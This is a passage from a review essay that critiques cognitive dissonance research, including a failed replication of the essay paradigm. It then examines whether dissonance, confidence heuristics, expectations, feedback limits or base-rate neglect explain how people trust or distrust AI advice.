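| Wrote about other policies, high choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

Students who were reminded that they could refuse felt freer, but they did not change their attitudes any more than those who were told to write. The difference in attitude change was 0.017 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.11, so even the upper limit is far below the earlier averages. Results did not vary significantly between laboratories.

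Arguing for the rise made students about half a point more favourable to it than writing about other policies did. Vaidis and colleagues note that this would fit Festinger's original theory, in which inconsistency matters more than choice. It would also fit self-persuasion, since people who spend several minutes thinking of reasons for a policy may find some of them convincing. Festinger and Carlsmith discussed a similar explanation in 1959.

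Students who argued for the rise also felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted, which Vaidis and colleagues take as evidence against Bem, but this shows only that the task was unpleasant. The discomfort supports dissonance theory only if it caused the change in attitude, and in the high-choice group the students who felt worst ended up *less* favourable to the rise. This result is hard to interpret, because the students who most hated the idea of higher fees probably found the essay most unpleasant and were also the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test the role of emotion.

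Defenders of the theory have focused on choice. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the low-choice group's average of 4.44 was near the middle of the scale, so these students may also have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that students who argued for the rise changed their attitudes only if they reported feeling free to refuse.

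The replicators responded in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They found nine earlier studies whose low-choice groups had felt even freer, yet the researchers still interpreted the results as support for dissonance. The replicators also point out that the reanalysis is correlational. Students strongly opposed to higher fees may have felt less free when writing in favour of them and also been less willing to change their minds.

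The random assignment is better evidence on this point. The high-choice group felt about two points freer, so if feeling free leads to more attitude change, that group should have changed more. It should also have changed more if people only need to feel free enough to pass some threshold, unless the threshold is so low that nearly everyone in the low-choice group had passed it. That is possible, but it would mean that the usual instructions no longer create a low-choice group.

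Some of the other objections have implausible implications. The Harmon-Joneses suggested that students might have blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 pandemic, but Sleegers and colleagues answer that this should also have removed the effect of writing the essay. The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that a short unrelated task at the start could have weakened the dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues reply that, if so, one would hardly expect to see dissonance in everyday life, where people are nearly always in the middle of something.

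Sleegers and colleagues also surveyed 104 studies that used the essay method. Excluding their own, the median study had 13.5 people per group. A study needs 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, a typical size in social psychology. With 13 or 14, the chance is roughly one in five. When studies this small mostly report success, many failures have probably gone unpublished, so the number of supporting experiments is a poor guide to how strong the effect is.

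Sleegers and colleagues tested only one way of producing dissonance, so they do not claim to have disproved the theory, and other methods may work better. Buttlar and colleagues point to a registered replication that supported research on people who care about animals but eat meat. But the claim that giving people a choice reliably increases attitude change in the standard essay experiment has failed.

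### What a dissonance explanation has to show

Because other processes can produce the same changes in belief, a change in the predicted direction is not enough to establish dissonance. An explanation that appeals to it should meet three conditions:

1. **An identifiable conflict.** Researchers should name the two cognitions and say why the opposite of one follows from the other for the people concerned. They should do this before they see the results, since it is nearly always possible to find some conflict afterwards.
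2. **Measured discomfort.** People with the conflict should report more discomfort, or show more physical signs of it, than people who do a similar task without the conflict.
3. **A change that relieves it.** People who change the belief or behaviour in question should feel better afterwards than people who had no opportunity to change it.

Festinger and Carlsmith met the first condition, and Vaidis and colleagues met the first two. The third has the least support. Elliot and Devine (1994) reported that discomfort fell after people changed their attitudes, but Elkin and Leippe (1986) found that it fell only when people forgot about the conflict. Elkin and Leippe had ten people per group, and Elliot and Devine had ten per group in one experiment and 24 in the other. A better test would use far larger groups, measure everyone's discomfort straight after the essay, and ask a random half for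 their attitude before measuring everyone's discomfort again. If changing an attitude brings relief, discomfort should fall further in the half who were asked for theirs.

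## Cognitive dissonance as an explanation of responses to AI advice

Dissonance could affect how people respond to AI when it contradicts an answer they have already given, when they rely on it and then discover that it was wrong, or when they choose an AI tool, or recommend it to colleagues, and find that it works badly. The conflicting beliefs differ between these situations, and people can relieve each conflict in several ways.

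| Situation | Conflicting beliefs | Ways out that protect or raise trust in the AI | Ways out that lower trust | Ways out that need not affect trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI contradicts the user | "I judged the answer to be A" and "a reliable system gives B" | Adopt B; decide that the subject is beyond her | Decide that the AI is unreliable, at least on this subject | Decide that the question is unimportant; look for more evidence |
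| The user relied on the AI and finds an error | "I followed this advice" and "it was wrong" | Call the error a rare exception; think of the time saved; blame her own wording of the question | Blame the AI for misleading her; stop using it | Decide that the error did no harm, or that she had no time to check |
| A chosen or recommended tool disappoints | "I chose this tool" and "it works badly" | Dwell on its good points; run down the alternatives; blame colleagues for misusing it | Withdraw the recommendation and switch tools | Decide that her employer left her no real choice |

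Suppose a woman copies a figure from an AI into a report and then learns that the AI invented it. If her knowledge of the error has an importance of 3 and her knowledge that the AI saves time has an importance of 1, Festinger and Carlsmith's ratio is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. She might tell herself that such errors are rare. If that belief has an importance of 2, the ratio falls to 3/(3 + 1 + 2), or 0.5, and she goes on trusting the AI. Or she might decide that the AI misled her and the mistake was not her fault. If this lowers the importance of the error to 1, the ratio falls to 1/(1 + 1), which is also 0.5, so she gets the same relief but trusts the AI less.

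### When the AI contradicts the user

Disagreeing with an AI doesn't necessarily cause dissonance, because a user who knows that both she and the AI make mistakes has no reason to expect that they will always agree. If she thinks each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, she should expect to disagree with it on fewer than 10% of questions with two possible answers. A disagreement would then surprise her, but it would probably trouble her only if she had something at stake, such as her view of herself as an expert.

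In a 2026 experiment, some students had to commit to an answer before seeing a language model's answer, which the researchers had made confident but wrong. Students tended to switch from the right answer to the model's wrong one, but their reported confidence did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the students felt tension between their own reasoning and an apparent authority, and switched to relieve it. The study did not measure this tension, and the researchers recommend that future studies do.

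They also take the unchanged confidence as a sign that the students had not really been persuaded. But persuasion can leave confidence unchanged. Suppose a student is 67% sure of her answer to a question with two possible answers, and thinks the model is right 80% of the time. By the disagreement formula, she should switch to the model's answer with the same 67% confidence.

Wrong advice can also raise confidence, as Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They chose questions that the AI would answer wrongly. People with access to its advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without access, but nearly twice as confident. Someone who would otherwise have said "I don't know" has no answer for the AI to contradict, so she can't be accepting the AI's answer because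 it conflicts with her own. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants asked for and followed the advice less.

*The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an algorithm can outperform a physician only by disagreeing with her. If she is right in 80% of cases and the algorithm in 90%, they must disagree in at least 10%. Marwaha and colleagues argue that physicians don't know how to use a prediction that conflicts with what they already believe, even when it would correct them, and suggest structured procedures for handling such cases. They use "dissonant" to mean little more than "conflicting". A physician could feel no discomfort about a disagreement and still not know how much weight to give the algorithm.

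In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues studied how physicians handle disagreements with an AI system. They asked 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians to think aloud while diagnosing patient cases with a system whose advice was sometimes wrong. Good and bad advice can look alike to a physician, because she knows only that she and the system disagree.

Jussupow and colleagues explain the physicians' successes and failures by metacognition, the way people monitor and control their own thinking. The physicians monitored both their own reasoning and the system's. Wrong diagnoses often followed when they did either badly, for example by relying on their beliefs instead of the patient's data or by searching too superficially for more information. This account doesn't require discomfort, because a physician who notices a disagreement may take it as a sign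 of a mistake and look at the scan again.

Dissonance might still affect how a physician re-examines a case after the AI disagrees with her. If she mainly wants to end her discomfort, she would stop searching once she had an acceptable reason to dismiss the disagreement, rather than continuing until she had enough evidence for the right diagnosis. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of physicians a weak excuse for the disagreement, such as a remark that the system sometimes has trouble with older scanners, in cases where the scanner was new. If physicians search to relieve discomfort, those given the excuse should feel better and search less, even though the excuse doesn't apply to the case.

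### Mood and workload in moral decisions

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tried to measure the tension that others had assumed. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without hearing anyone else. A second group joined a video call with six people who secretly worked for the researchers and all gave the same scripted answers. The rest heard answers from what they believed was an AI, with or without a short explanation based on an ethical principle. A human assistant was actually playing recordings in a robotic voice.

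On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against accepted moral norms. Participants gave their own answer aloud after hearing the others, then wrote an answer on a private form. Venerina and colleagues report that the AI with explanations influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and that the AI without explanations influenced them less.

The researchers' measure of influence is hard to interpret. They compared each person's answers with "predicted" answers taken from the control group, and counted a smaller distance as more conformity. But the scripted answers were supposed to contradict the control group's, so a smaller distance should mean less conformity. The interviews suggest that the researchers may have ranked the conditions correctly but described the measure incorrectly, since people who heard the AI without explanations often dismissed it as an untrained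 or soulless machine.

Venerina and colleagues predicted that hearing answers that contradicted their own would make people tense, and that this would affect their mood and how hard the task felt. Participants rated how strongly they felt each of a list of emotions before and after the 18 dilemmas, and rated their workload afterwards on a standard scale. Negative feelings rose by 2.17 points and positive feelings fell by 1.63, but these changes did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the control group had heard nothing that contradicted them. The dilemmas themselves seem to have upset people. Workload did not differ significantly between the three groups that heard other answers.

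These results don't meet the second requirement on the checklist for a dissonance explanation, measured discomfort, but they don't rule discomfort out. With about 41 people per group, a simple two-group comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations and would often miss a smaller one. The final mood questionnaire also came after all 18 dilemmas, when people who had relieved their discomfort by going along with the AI might already have felt fine. To detect such discomfort, researchers would have to ask people how they felt after they heard the AI's advice but before they answered. They would also need people's answers from before the advice to tell which participants the AI contradicted.

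In the human group, 56% of the answers that people gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote on private forms, compared with 2.6% for the AI with explanations and 0.8% for the AI without them. Saying something one doesn't believe is the classic cause of dissonance, so the human group should have felt the most. Yet their mood was no worse than that of the other groups, and their private opinions often stayed different from what they had said. Defenders of the theory could reply that a unanimous group is a good excuse for saying something false, as $20 was for Festinger and Carlsmith's students. This would explain the result, but it would also suggest that people who privately adopted the AI's answers had no public falsehood to justify.

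In the interviews, mostly people in the human group described anxiety, pressure and fear of judgement. One participant who heard the AI without explanations said a crowd might judge him, but asked what an AI could do to him. People who heard the explanations more often described the AI as a guide that had helped them think, and said the decision was still their own. This suggests that people followed the AI with explanations because they found it convincing. However, the interviews covered only 20 people from each group, and Venerina and colleagues use them as illustrations.

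Venerina and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liel and Zalmanson that does connect discomfort with following an AI. In that study, pressure to conform, including discomfort at disagreeing with an AI that seemed able to reason, partly accounted for conformity. This comes closer to supporting a dissonance explanation. But a person who begins to suspect that her answer is wrong may well feel uncomfortable and switch without the discomfort causing the switch.

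Researchers could ask about such feelings directly. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with 50 prediction tasks and advice from several AIs, recorded how often participants switched to the AIs' answer and how their confidence changed. Afterwards, participants reported whether they had felt pressured, decided on their own initiative or found the advice confusing. Pressure and confusion are not the same as dissonance, and one set of questions after 50 tasks can't show how people felt when they switched on a particular one. Asking the same questions after each disagreement would be more useful.

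### Discomfort about being watched

Discomfort that doesn't come from a conflict between the user's answer and the AI's can also reduce reliance on AI. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) asked 220 people in the United States to identify objects in 50 blurred pictures. For each picture, they chose one of 16 categories, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. Their own first answers were right less than half the time, and they earned a bonus only if their final answer to one randomly chosen picture was right.

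All participants had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew that a researcher would use the call to review how often they had used the AI and compare them with the average. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants who did not expect a review switched to its recommendation 79% of the time. Those who expected one switched 6.9 percentage points less often, and their final accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% for the other group.

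Just before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 who expected no review. Almog randomised the review, so it probably caused both the extra discomfort and the lower use of the AI. However, people were reporting how they felt about the call, and they can dislike being judged without holding conflicting beliefs. Both groups also had the same kind of disagreements with the AI and differed only in the audience they expected, so those disagreements can't explain why one group followed the AI less.

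Almog's explanation, that people didn't want to look as if the machine had done their work, is simpler than one based on dissonance. In a dissonance account, a participant might want to think of herself as capable and find that this conflicts with relying on a machine, and an audience would make the conflict harder to ignore. But if she had held back from using the AI to protect her opinion of herself, she should then have justified this by deciding that she had used it well. Only 38 of the people who expected a review strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, against 55 of the others, so they seem to have known that they were leaving good advice unused.

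The result also creates a problem for experiments on dissonance. A participant who keeps a wrong answer after telling a researcher about it may be defending her beliefs, or she may be worried about what the researcher thinks of her. Measuring general discomfort can't distinguish these explanations. It would be more useful to ask participants specifically about the conflict, for example how much it bothers them that they and the AI disagree, and to have them answer without anyone watching.

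### When the AI turns out to have been wrong

The beliefs "I relied on this" and "it was wrong" conflict more clearly than two different answers do, because people normally try to rely on things that work. Two papers from 2026 apply dissonance to hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce.

Liu, Jiang and Pang, in *GAI hallucinations and user dependence* (2026), showed 546 people in China the same conversation between a user and an AI about a standard for quantum encryption, a subject few of them knew anything about. Half read that experts had verified the AI's answer, and half that it contained false or fabricated information. Everyone then rated their trust in AI, frustration and dissonance, and how controllable the AI's answers seemed. They also answered questions about their dependence on AI, such as whether they used it to escape from problems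 or found it hard to cut down.

People who read that the answer was false reported much more dissonance (5.14 against 2.92 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less dependence (2.94 against 3.25). Across all participants, dissonance was associated with less dependence (a correlation of −0.33), but it was associated with more dependence in a regression that held the label and the other three responses constant. The table shows how much each response contributed to the difference in dependence between the groups. Liu and colleagues calculated each contribution by multiplying the label's effect on the response by the response's association with dependence.

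| Response | Effect of the "false" label | Association with dependence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −1.076 | +0.528 | −0.568 |
| Dissonance | +2.227 | +0.196 | +0.436 |
| Controllability | −0.964 | +0.190 | −0.184 |
| Frustration | +1.740 | −0.209 | −0.363 |
| Not explained by these responses | | | +0.360 |
| Total | | | −0.319 |

The positive figure for dissonance might support the theory. People who need an AI and learn that it makes things up could resolve the conflict by treating the error as an exception and continuing to rely on it. But dependence may produce the doubt instead of the other way round. One of the statements used to measure dissonance was "I wondered if I really needed to rely on this model's response", and people who depend heavily on AI have more reason to wonder this than people who hardly use it.

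The study also does poorly on the checklist. The participants had not asked the AI anything or acted on its answer, so they had no reliance to justify. The statement about wondering whether to rely on the response measures doubt, which anyone should feel about an answer labelled false and which need not be upsetting. The study did not measure whether doubt fell when people changed their view of the AI. And 78% of the people who saw the "verified" label were students, against 63% of the others, a larger gap than random assignment of individuals would normally produce, although adjusting for occupation and education barely changed the estimates. Liu and colleagues say that their results do not show that anyone used AI more to relieve distress, and that they cannot establish causation.

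In *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people question a shop's chatbot about a rice cooker. Its scripted replies contained either two or six false statements, including a claim that the 1.6-litre cooker held 16 litres. Participants had read the product page and could reread it during the conversation. Half of them then received an apology and a correction from what appeared to be a human employee.

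In the first experiment, with 236 people, ratings of the chatbot's service fell from 5.48 to 2.73 as errors rose from two to six. They fell less, from 5.77 to 3.87, when the employee stepped in. The second experiment, with 364 people, added measures of dissonance and frustration. More errors increased both, and people who reported more of either gave lower ratings. The employee's message weakened the effect of the errors on frustration but not on dissonance.

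Chen and colleagues suggest that people expected accurate information, felt uncomfortable when they found mistakes, and marked the chatbot down to bring their opinion into line with what had happened. But customers could rate a chatbot that makes six mistakes below one that makes two because it is worse, without wanting to relieve any discomfort. The strong correlation between dissonance and ratings (−0.69) doesn't help to separate these explanations, because people who noticed more errors would naturally report more dissonance and give lower ratings under either one. If marking the chatbot down brought relief, people who did so should have felt better afterwards than equally troubled people who had no chance to rate it. The experiment couldn't test this because everyone reported their dissonance and their rating in the same questionnaire.

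The employee's failure to reduce dissonance is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues suggest that the conflict is deep-seated and difficult to repair. However, an apology confirming that the chatbot was wrong gives the customer no reason to think the chatbot met her expectations after all. The apology solves her practical problem, which may be why she felt less frustrated.

### Choosing or recommending a disappointing tool

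None of these experiments let people choose the AI that later failed them. Chen and colleagues assigned participants a chatbot and a product, and asked them to play a busy, single office worker. This leaves out much of what could make an error personally uncomfortable. A manager who persuaded her firm to buy an AI tool has a stronger reason to defend it than a customer who happened to use a shop's chatbot.

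The closest research is on smart-home devices. Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Marikyan and colleagues of dissonance and coping among owners whose devices had performed worse than they expected. Liu and colleagues took their dissonance questions from that study. Questions about whether relying on a product was the right decision make more sense for someone who has bought a device than for someone reading another person's conversation.

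Recommending a tool might protect trust in it more reliably than simply using it does. The manager can't undo having recommended it, and withdrawing the recommendation would be embarrassing, so she may find it easier to decide that the tool is good and her colleagues are using it badly. But she may also have recommended it because she already liked it or knew more about it, and she might have kept trusting it without any dissonance. Almog's result adds the possibility that she defends the tool in public but privately thinks it is poor.

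To separate the effect of choosing an AI system from any existing preference for it, researchers could use two identical systems with meaningless names. A random half of participants would choose a system, the rest would be assigned one, and everyone would see the same mistakes. The choosers would have had no reason to prefer either system, so any extra trust would have to come from choosing. Bem's theory that people infer their attitudes from their actions would also predict extra trust. To attribute it to cognitive dissonance, researchers would have to show that the mistakes made choosers more uncomfortable than the other participants, and that defending the system in a private rating made choosers feel better.

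### Why the theory fits both yielding and resisting

People respond in opposite ways to advice that conflicts with their own judgment. Jussupow and colleagues cite studies in which physicians often ignored a system's advice, and others in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. Writers have used dissonance to explain both responses. The researchers who tested students saw them give in to the AI and attributed this to dissonance. In the position paper *Cognitive Dissonance Artificial Intelligence (CD-AI)*, Deliu (2025) describes a user who disagrees with an AI about economic policy and relieves the dissonance by rejecting its answer, doubting its credibility or holding more firmly to her own view.

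Deliu also thinks that dissonance can make people reason better. She proposes an AI that presents strong arguments for opposite conclusions, withholds its own conclusion and asks users which argument challenges them most. So dissonance might make a user accept the AI's answer, reject it or think harder about it. She offers no data on which response is most likely.

Studies of how people respond to AI errors also give dissonance theory little support, because the theory would have accommodated the opposite of each result. Liu and colleagues proposed that dissonance would accompany greater dependence, and Chen and colleagues that it would lead to lower ratings. Both cite a 2025 study by Zhou and Zhang that links dissonance to people giving up AI from time to time. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can think badly of a tool and still find it hard to stop using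 it.

Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that people will change the belief that least resists change. A radiologist who has already signed her diagnosis should reject the AI's answer, while a student who has guessed should accept it. The disagreement formula makes much the same prediction without assuming that people feel any discomfort, since the radiologist is probably surer of her answer and has better grounds for it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how committed people are without changing how sure they are. They could have a random half of participants privately record their answer as final before unexpectedly letting them revise it. If those participants kept their answers more often than equally confident people who had not recorded theirs as final, the commitment would be the likely reason.

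A better test would detect dissonance whether people switch to the AI's answer or keep their own. As in Zanna and Cooper's experiment, researchers could give people something else to blame for their tension, by telling a random half of participants that the screen's flicker makes some people tense. An AI would then contradict everyone. If people switch to the AI's answer to relieve discomfort, those told about the flicker should switch less than the others. If people protect their own answer by deciding that the AI is unreliable, those told about the flicker should judge it more reliable than the others do. People who are only weighing the evidence have no reason to respond to the remark about the flicker. The groups would have to be far larger than Zanna and Cooper's.

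## Explanations that need neither overconfidence nor dissonance

People could trust an inflated confidence score without overrating themselves or feeling any conflict. They might assume that a confident adviser is usually right, or expect computers to be accurate. They might see too few outcomes to learn otherwise, or stop checking because the AI agrees with them.

### Taking confidence as a sign of accuracy

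The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking an adviser's expressed confidence as a sign of accuracy. Price and Stone (2004) presented evidence for it, and Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that people give confident advisers more credit until they learn that the advisers were wrong. Someone who treats an AI system like a confident human adviser will believe its score for the same reason.

People have good reason to treat each other's confidence as a sign of accuracy. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, describe earlier research in which people were usually more confident when they were more likely to be right, and groups made better decisions than individuals only when their members shared how confident they were. Someone who ignored advisers' confidence until she had checked their records would lose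 a lot of useful information.

Confidence is a weaker reason to trust a machine than a person. Colombatto and Fleming point out that some models become more confident as a task gets harder, whereas people usually become less confident. A colleague who bluffs also risks her reputation, but a program has no such reputation to lose, and its users often never find out that it was wrong.

Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate the order of the scores from their level. Expecting answers marked 90% to be right more often than answers marked 60% assumes only that the scores have some discrimination, whereas expecting answers marked 90% to be right 90% of the time assumes calibration, which is a much stronger assumption. Suppose a user thinks that half of all AI systems are calibrated and the other half overstate their accuracy by 20 points. She should then read a score of 90% as 80%,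 even before seeing any outcomes. Taking the score at face value would be a mistake for her even by the evidence standard, though it might not be for someone who had never heard of overconfident AI systems.

The confidence heuristic fits how people in the second city experiment stopped trusting inflated scores, but it doesn't explain why those who learned that their AI was underconfident then followed it too little.

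### What people expect of machines

When a system shows no score, users have to guess how sure it is. Colombatto and Fleming studied these guesses in seven preregistered experiments. In the first, 113 people looked for a faint striped pattern in one of two patches of visual noise, then watched another person and a robot do the same task. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices and response times from the same formulas, so they differed only in how the experiment presented them.

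People gave the robot an average of 54 and the person 46. The table shows this result and those of the other experiments that compared a machine with a person in this way.

| Task | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, robot with human-like response times | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding a pattern, robot with fast, regular response times | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding a pattern, "computer algorithm" with no picture | 56.8 | 48.0 |
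| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

On average, the gap vanished for emotions, which suggested to Colombatto and Fleming that people rate a machine as more confident when they think it is good at the task. However, people gave higher ratings to whichever they watched second, the person or the machine. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing other people's odd choices made the machine look better. A simpler possibility is that ratings drifted upwards during this experiment, which would produce the same pattern.

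The last experiment tested the role of beliefs about accuracy more directly. Participants watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and learned after each choice whether it was correct. The feedback then stopped, and both algorithms were right about 65% of the time. Participants still rated the algorithm that had been more accurate as more confident, by 58.9 to 55.1.

Beliefs about accuracy therefore affect perceived confidence, but only slightly, since a 25-point difference in accuracy moved the ratings by less than four points. At that rate, to explain the gap in the first experiment, people would have to expect the robot to be right about 57 percentage points more often than the person, which is hardly possible in a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. The comparison is rough, because people may hold their beliefs about robots more firmly than beliefs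 they formed from a few dozen examples. But it supports Colombatto and Fleming's suggestion that people also have a general tendency to see machines as confident.

People can see a machine as confident without believing it. In another of the experiments, 52 people did the pattern task, saw advice from an algorithm or a person, and could then change their answer. They switched in 29.5% of the cases where the advice contradicted them. The odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm, although the researchers had matched the two advisers' accuracy. Colombatto and Fleming take this as a sign that perceived confidence affects whether people follow advice, but nobody in this experiment rated the advisers' confidence. Participants may have followed the algorithm only because they expected it to be more accurate.

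In their first experiment, Colombatto and Fleming also tested whether participants whose confidence better separated their own right and wrong answers read the confidence of the person and the robot more finely. They found no correlation (−0.06), which gives no support to the idea that poor self-knowledge leads people to misread machines. But this analysis covers only discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether people who are overconfident about themselves also see too much confidence in a machine.

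### When people expect too much

Expectations can cause over-reliance without any score at all. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describe a user who thinks she has probability *p* of being right and expects the AI to be right with probability *e*. She switches to its answer if *e* is greater than *p*. If the AI is actually right with probability *a*, she relies on it too much whenever

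*e* > *p* > *a*

This is the same condition as for being misled by an inflated score, except that her expectation replaces the score. If someone tells her *a*, she will compare it with *p* and make the better choice.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s. Three contestants claim to be the same person, and two of them are lying. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth in each. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. Only some participants learned its accuracy.

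Participants who did not know that their AI was right only 20% of the time became less accurate than they had been alone, while those who knew did not lose accuracy. With the AI that was right 60% of the time, people improved by about as much whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked people how well they expected the AI to do. They attribute the undue reliance entirely to people expecting the AI to perform better than it did.

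The expectations may have been sensible, though. The guesses came from a GPT-4-based system that identified the right contestant in 56% of the 132 available transcripts, compared with 33% for random guessing. To create the weak adviser, the researchers randomly picked one transcript that the system had got right and four that it had got wrong. Someone who knew the system's full record would have expected it to do well and followed it too. Relying on it would have been a mistake by the accuracy standard but not by the evidence standard.

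Bhattacharya and colleagues also describe a study by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), in which only a minority of people chose to consult a lie-detection algorithm, but those who did almost always followed it. Whether people consulted it was related to how well they expected it to do compared with themselves. If people who expect little of an AI don't consult it, they have no chance to find out whether they were wrong about it.

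### How many answers it takes to learn

People could correct mistaken expectations by tracking how often an AI is right, but small errors in confidence scores take a long time to notice. Suppose a user wants to know whether answers marked 80% are right 80% or 70% of the time, and at first thinks the two equally likely. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 0.70/0.80, or 7/8, and each wrong answer by 0.30/0.20, or 3/2. The table shows what she should believe if exactly 70% of the answers are right.

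| Answers checked | Wrong answers | Odds in favour of 70% | Probability that the true figure is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 40 | 12 | 3.1 to 1 | 76% |
| 100 | 30 | 16.7 to 1 | 94% |

She would need about 106 answers for the odds to reach 20 to 1, far more than the ten practice photographs in the city experiments. Larger errors take fewer answers to detect. If answers marked 90% are right only 70% of the time, about 20 are enough to reach the same odds.

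Learning is even slower outside the laboratory. A user who gets ten answers marked 80% each week, and finds out whether two of them were right, would need about a year to collect 106 outcomes. By then the developer may well have replaced the model. She would also have to keep separate records for different subjects, since calibration varies between them. A person who still trusts a slightly inflated score after months of use may have seen too few outcomes to detect the inflation.

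### Physicians who kept to a mistaken classification

Sometimes people do get feedback but seem not to use it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with a new drug for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

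The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues take the correct rating to be the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

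| | Patients given the drug: high / low sensitivity | Rated effectiveness: high / low sensitivity | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | 89% / 56% | 69.5 / 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | 78% / 37% | 67.6 / 47.2 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians trusted the classification and struggled to learn from evidence against it. But this evidence was weaker than it looks. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 patients with the favourable label and 17 with the unfavourable one, so the difference between the two recovery rates has a 95% margin of error of about 28 percentage points. To judge how much the drug helped, physicians also needed to know how many patients recovered without it, but the average physician left only about three patients with the favourable label untreated. Physicians' ratings differed by 18.5 points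 between the labels, a difference they could not rule out from their own patients' results, so a physician who began with some confidence in the AI had no strong reason to abandon it.

Their belief in the useless drug is harder to defend. Across both labels, the average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. That was enough to show that any benefit was probably below 25 points, yet the ratings averaged 57. Ratings for patients with the favourable label were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so the physicians may have understood the scale differently and reported how often the drug seemed to work, without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway. This would be a mistake about the drug more than about the AI.

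The experiments show how advice can limit the evidence people collect about it. Physicians who believed the label gave the drug to fewer patients with supposedly low sensitivity, so they saw fewer of them recover after taking it. Physicians who gave these patients the drug more often also rated it as more effective for them (correlations of 0.40 and 0.57 in the two experiments). The researchers could have separated a failure to collect evidence from a failure to use it if all the physicians had seen the same balanced set of treated and untreated patients.

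The pattern does not seem to be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had already found it in 2025 among internet volunteers who had not been told that the classification came from an AI. In their first experiment with physicians, neither attitudes to AI nor how reliable the classification seemed had a significant effect on how often physicians gave the drug. The experiments had no confidence scores, but a user who consults an AI only when it displays high confidence could limit her evidence in the same way, because she would never learn how often its low-confidence answers were right.

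### Ignoring how common something is

People can also misjudge an AI's answer because they ignore how likely it was to be true before the AI gave it, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues propose that base-rate neglect explains many cases of over-reliance. They define over-reliance as accepting an AI's suggestion while ignoring other relevant information, so it can occur even when the suggestion is right.

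Suppose a system examines scans for a disease. Let *r* be the share of ill patients that it flags, *f* the share of healthy patients that it flags by mistake, and *h* the share of all patients who are ill. By Bayes' rule,

P(ill, given that the system flags the scan) = *rh* / [*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)]

If the system flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and 5% of patients are ill, a flagged patient has only a 19% chance of being ill. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe two ways of getting this wrong. A doctor might assume that illness and health were equally likely before the flag, which gives 82%. Or she might confuse the chance that an ill patient gets flagged with the chance that a flagged patient is ill, which gives 90%. Either mistake would make her trust the flag far too much, and neither requires an especially high opinion of herself or the system.

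The same mistake can lead to too little trust. If 90% of patients were ill, a flagged patient would have a 98% chance of being ill, and both shortcuts would give too low a figure.

Base-rate neglect fits plain verdicts better than confidence scores. A calibrated score already reflects how common the disease is, so a doctor who adjusted it for that would count the same information twice. She does need to adjust it if the developers calibrated it on a different population. Suppose they used a collection of scans in which half the patients were ill, and a new patient gets a score of 90%. In a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, the probability that this patient is ill is only 32%, assuming that ill and healthy patients' scans look the same in both places. A doctor who believes the 90% has neglected the base rate, but to correct the score she would have to know how common the disease was in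 the developers' collection, which she can't learn from the score itself.

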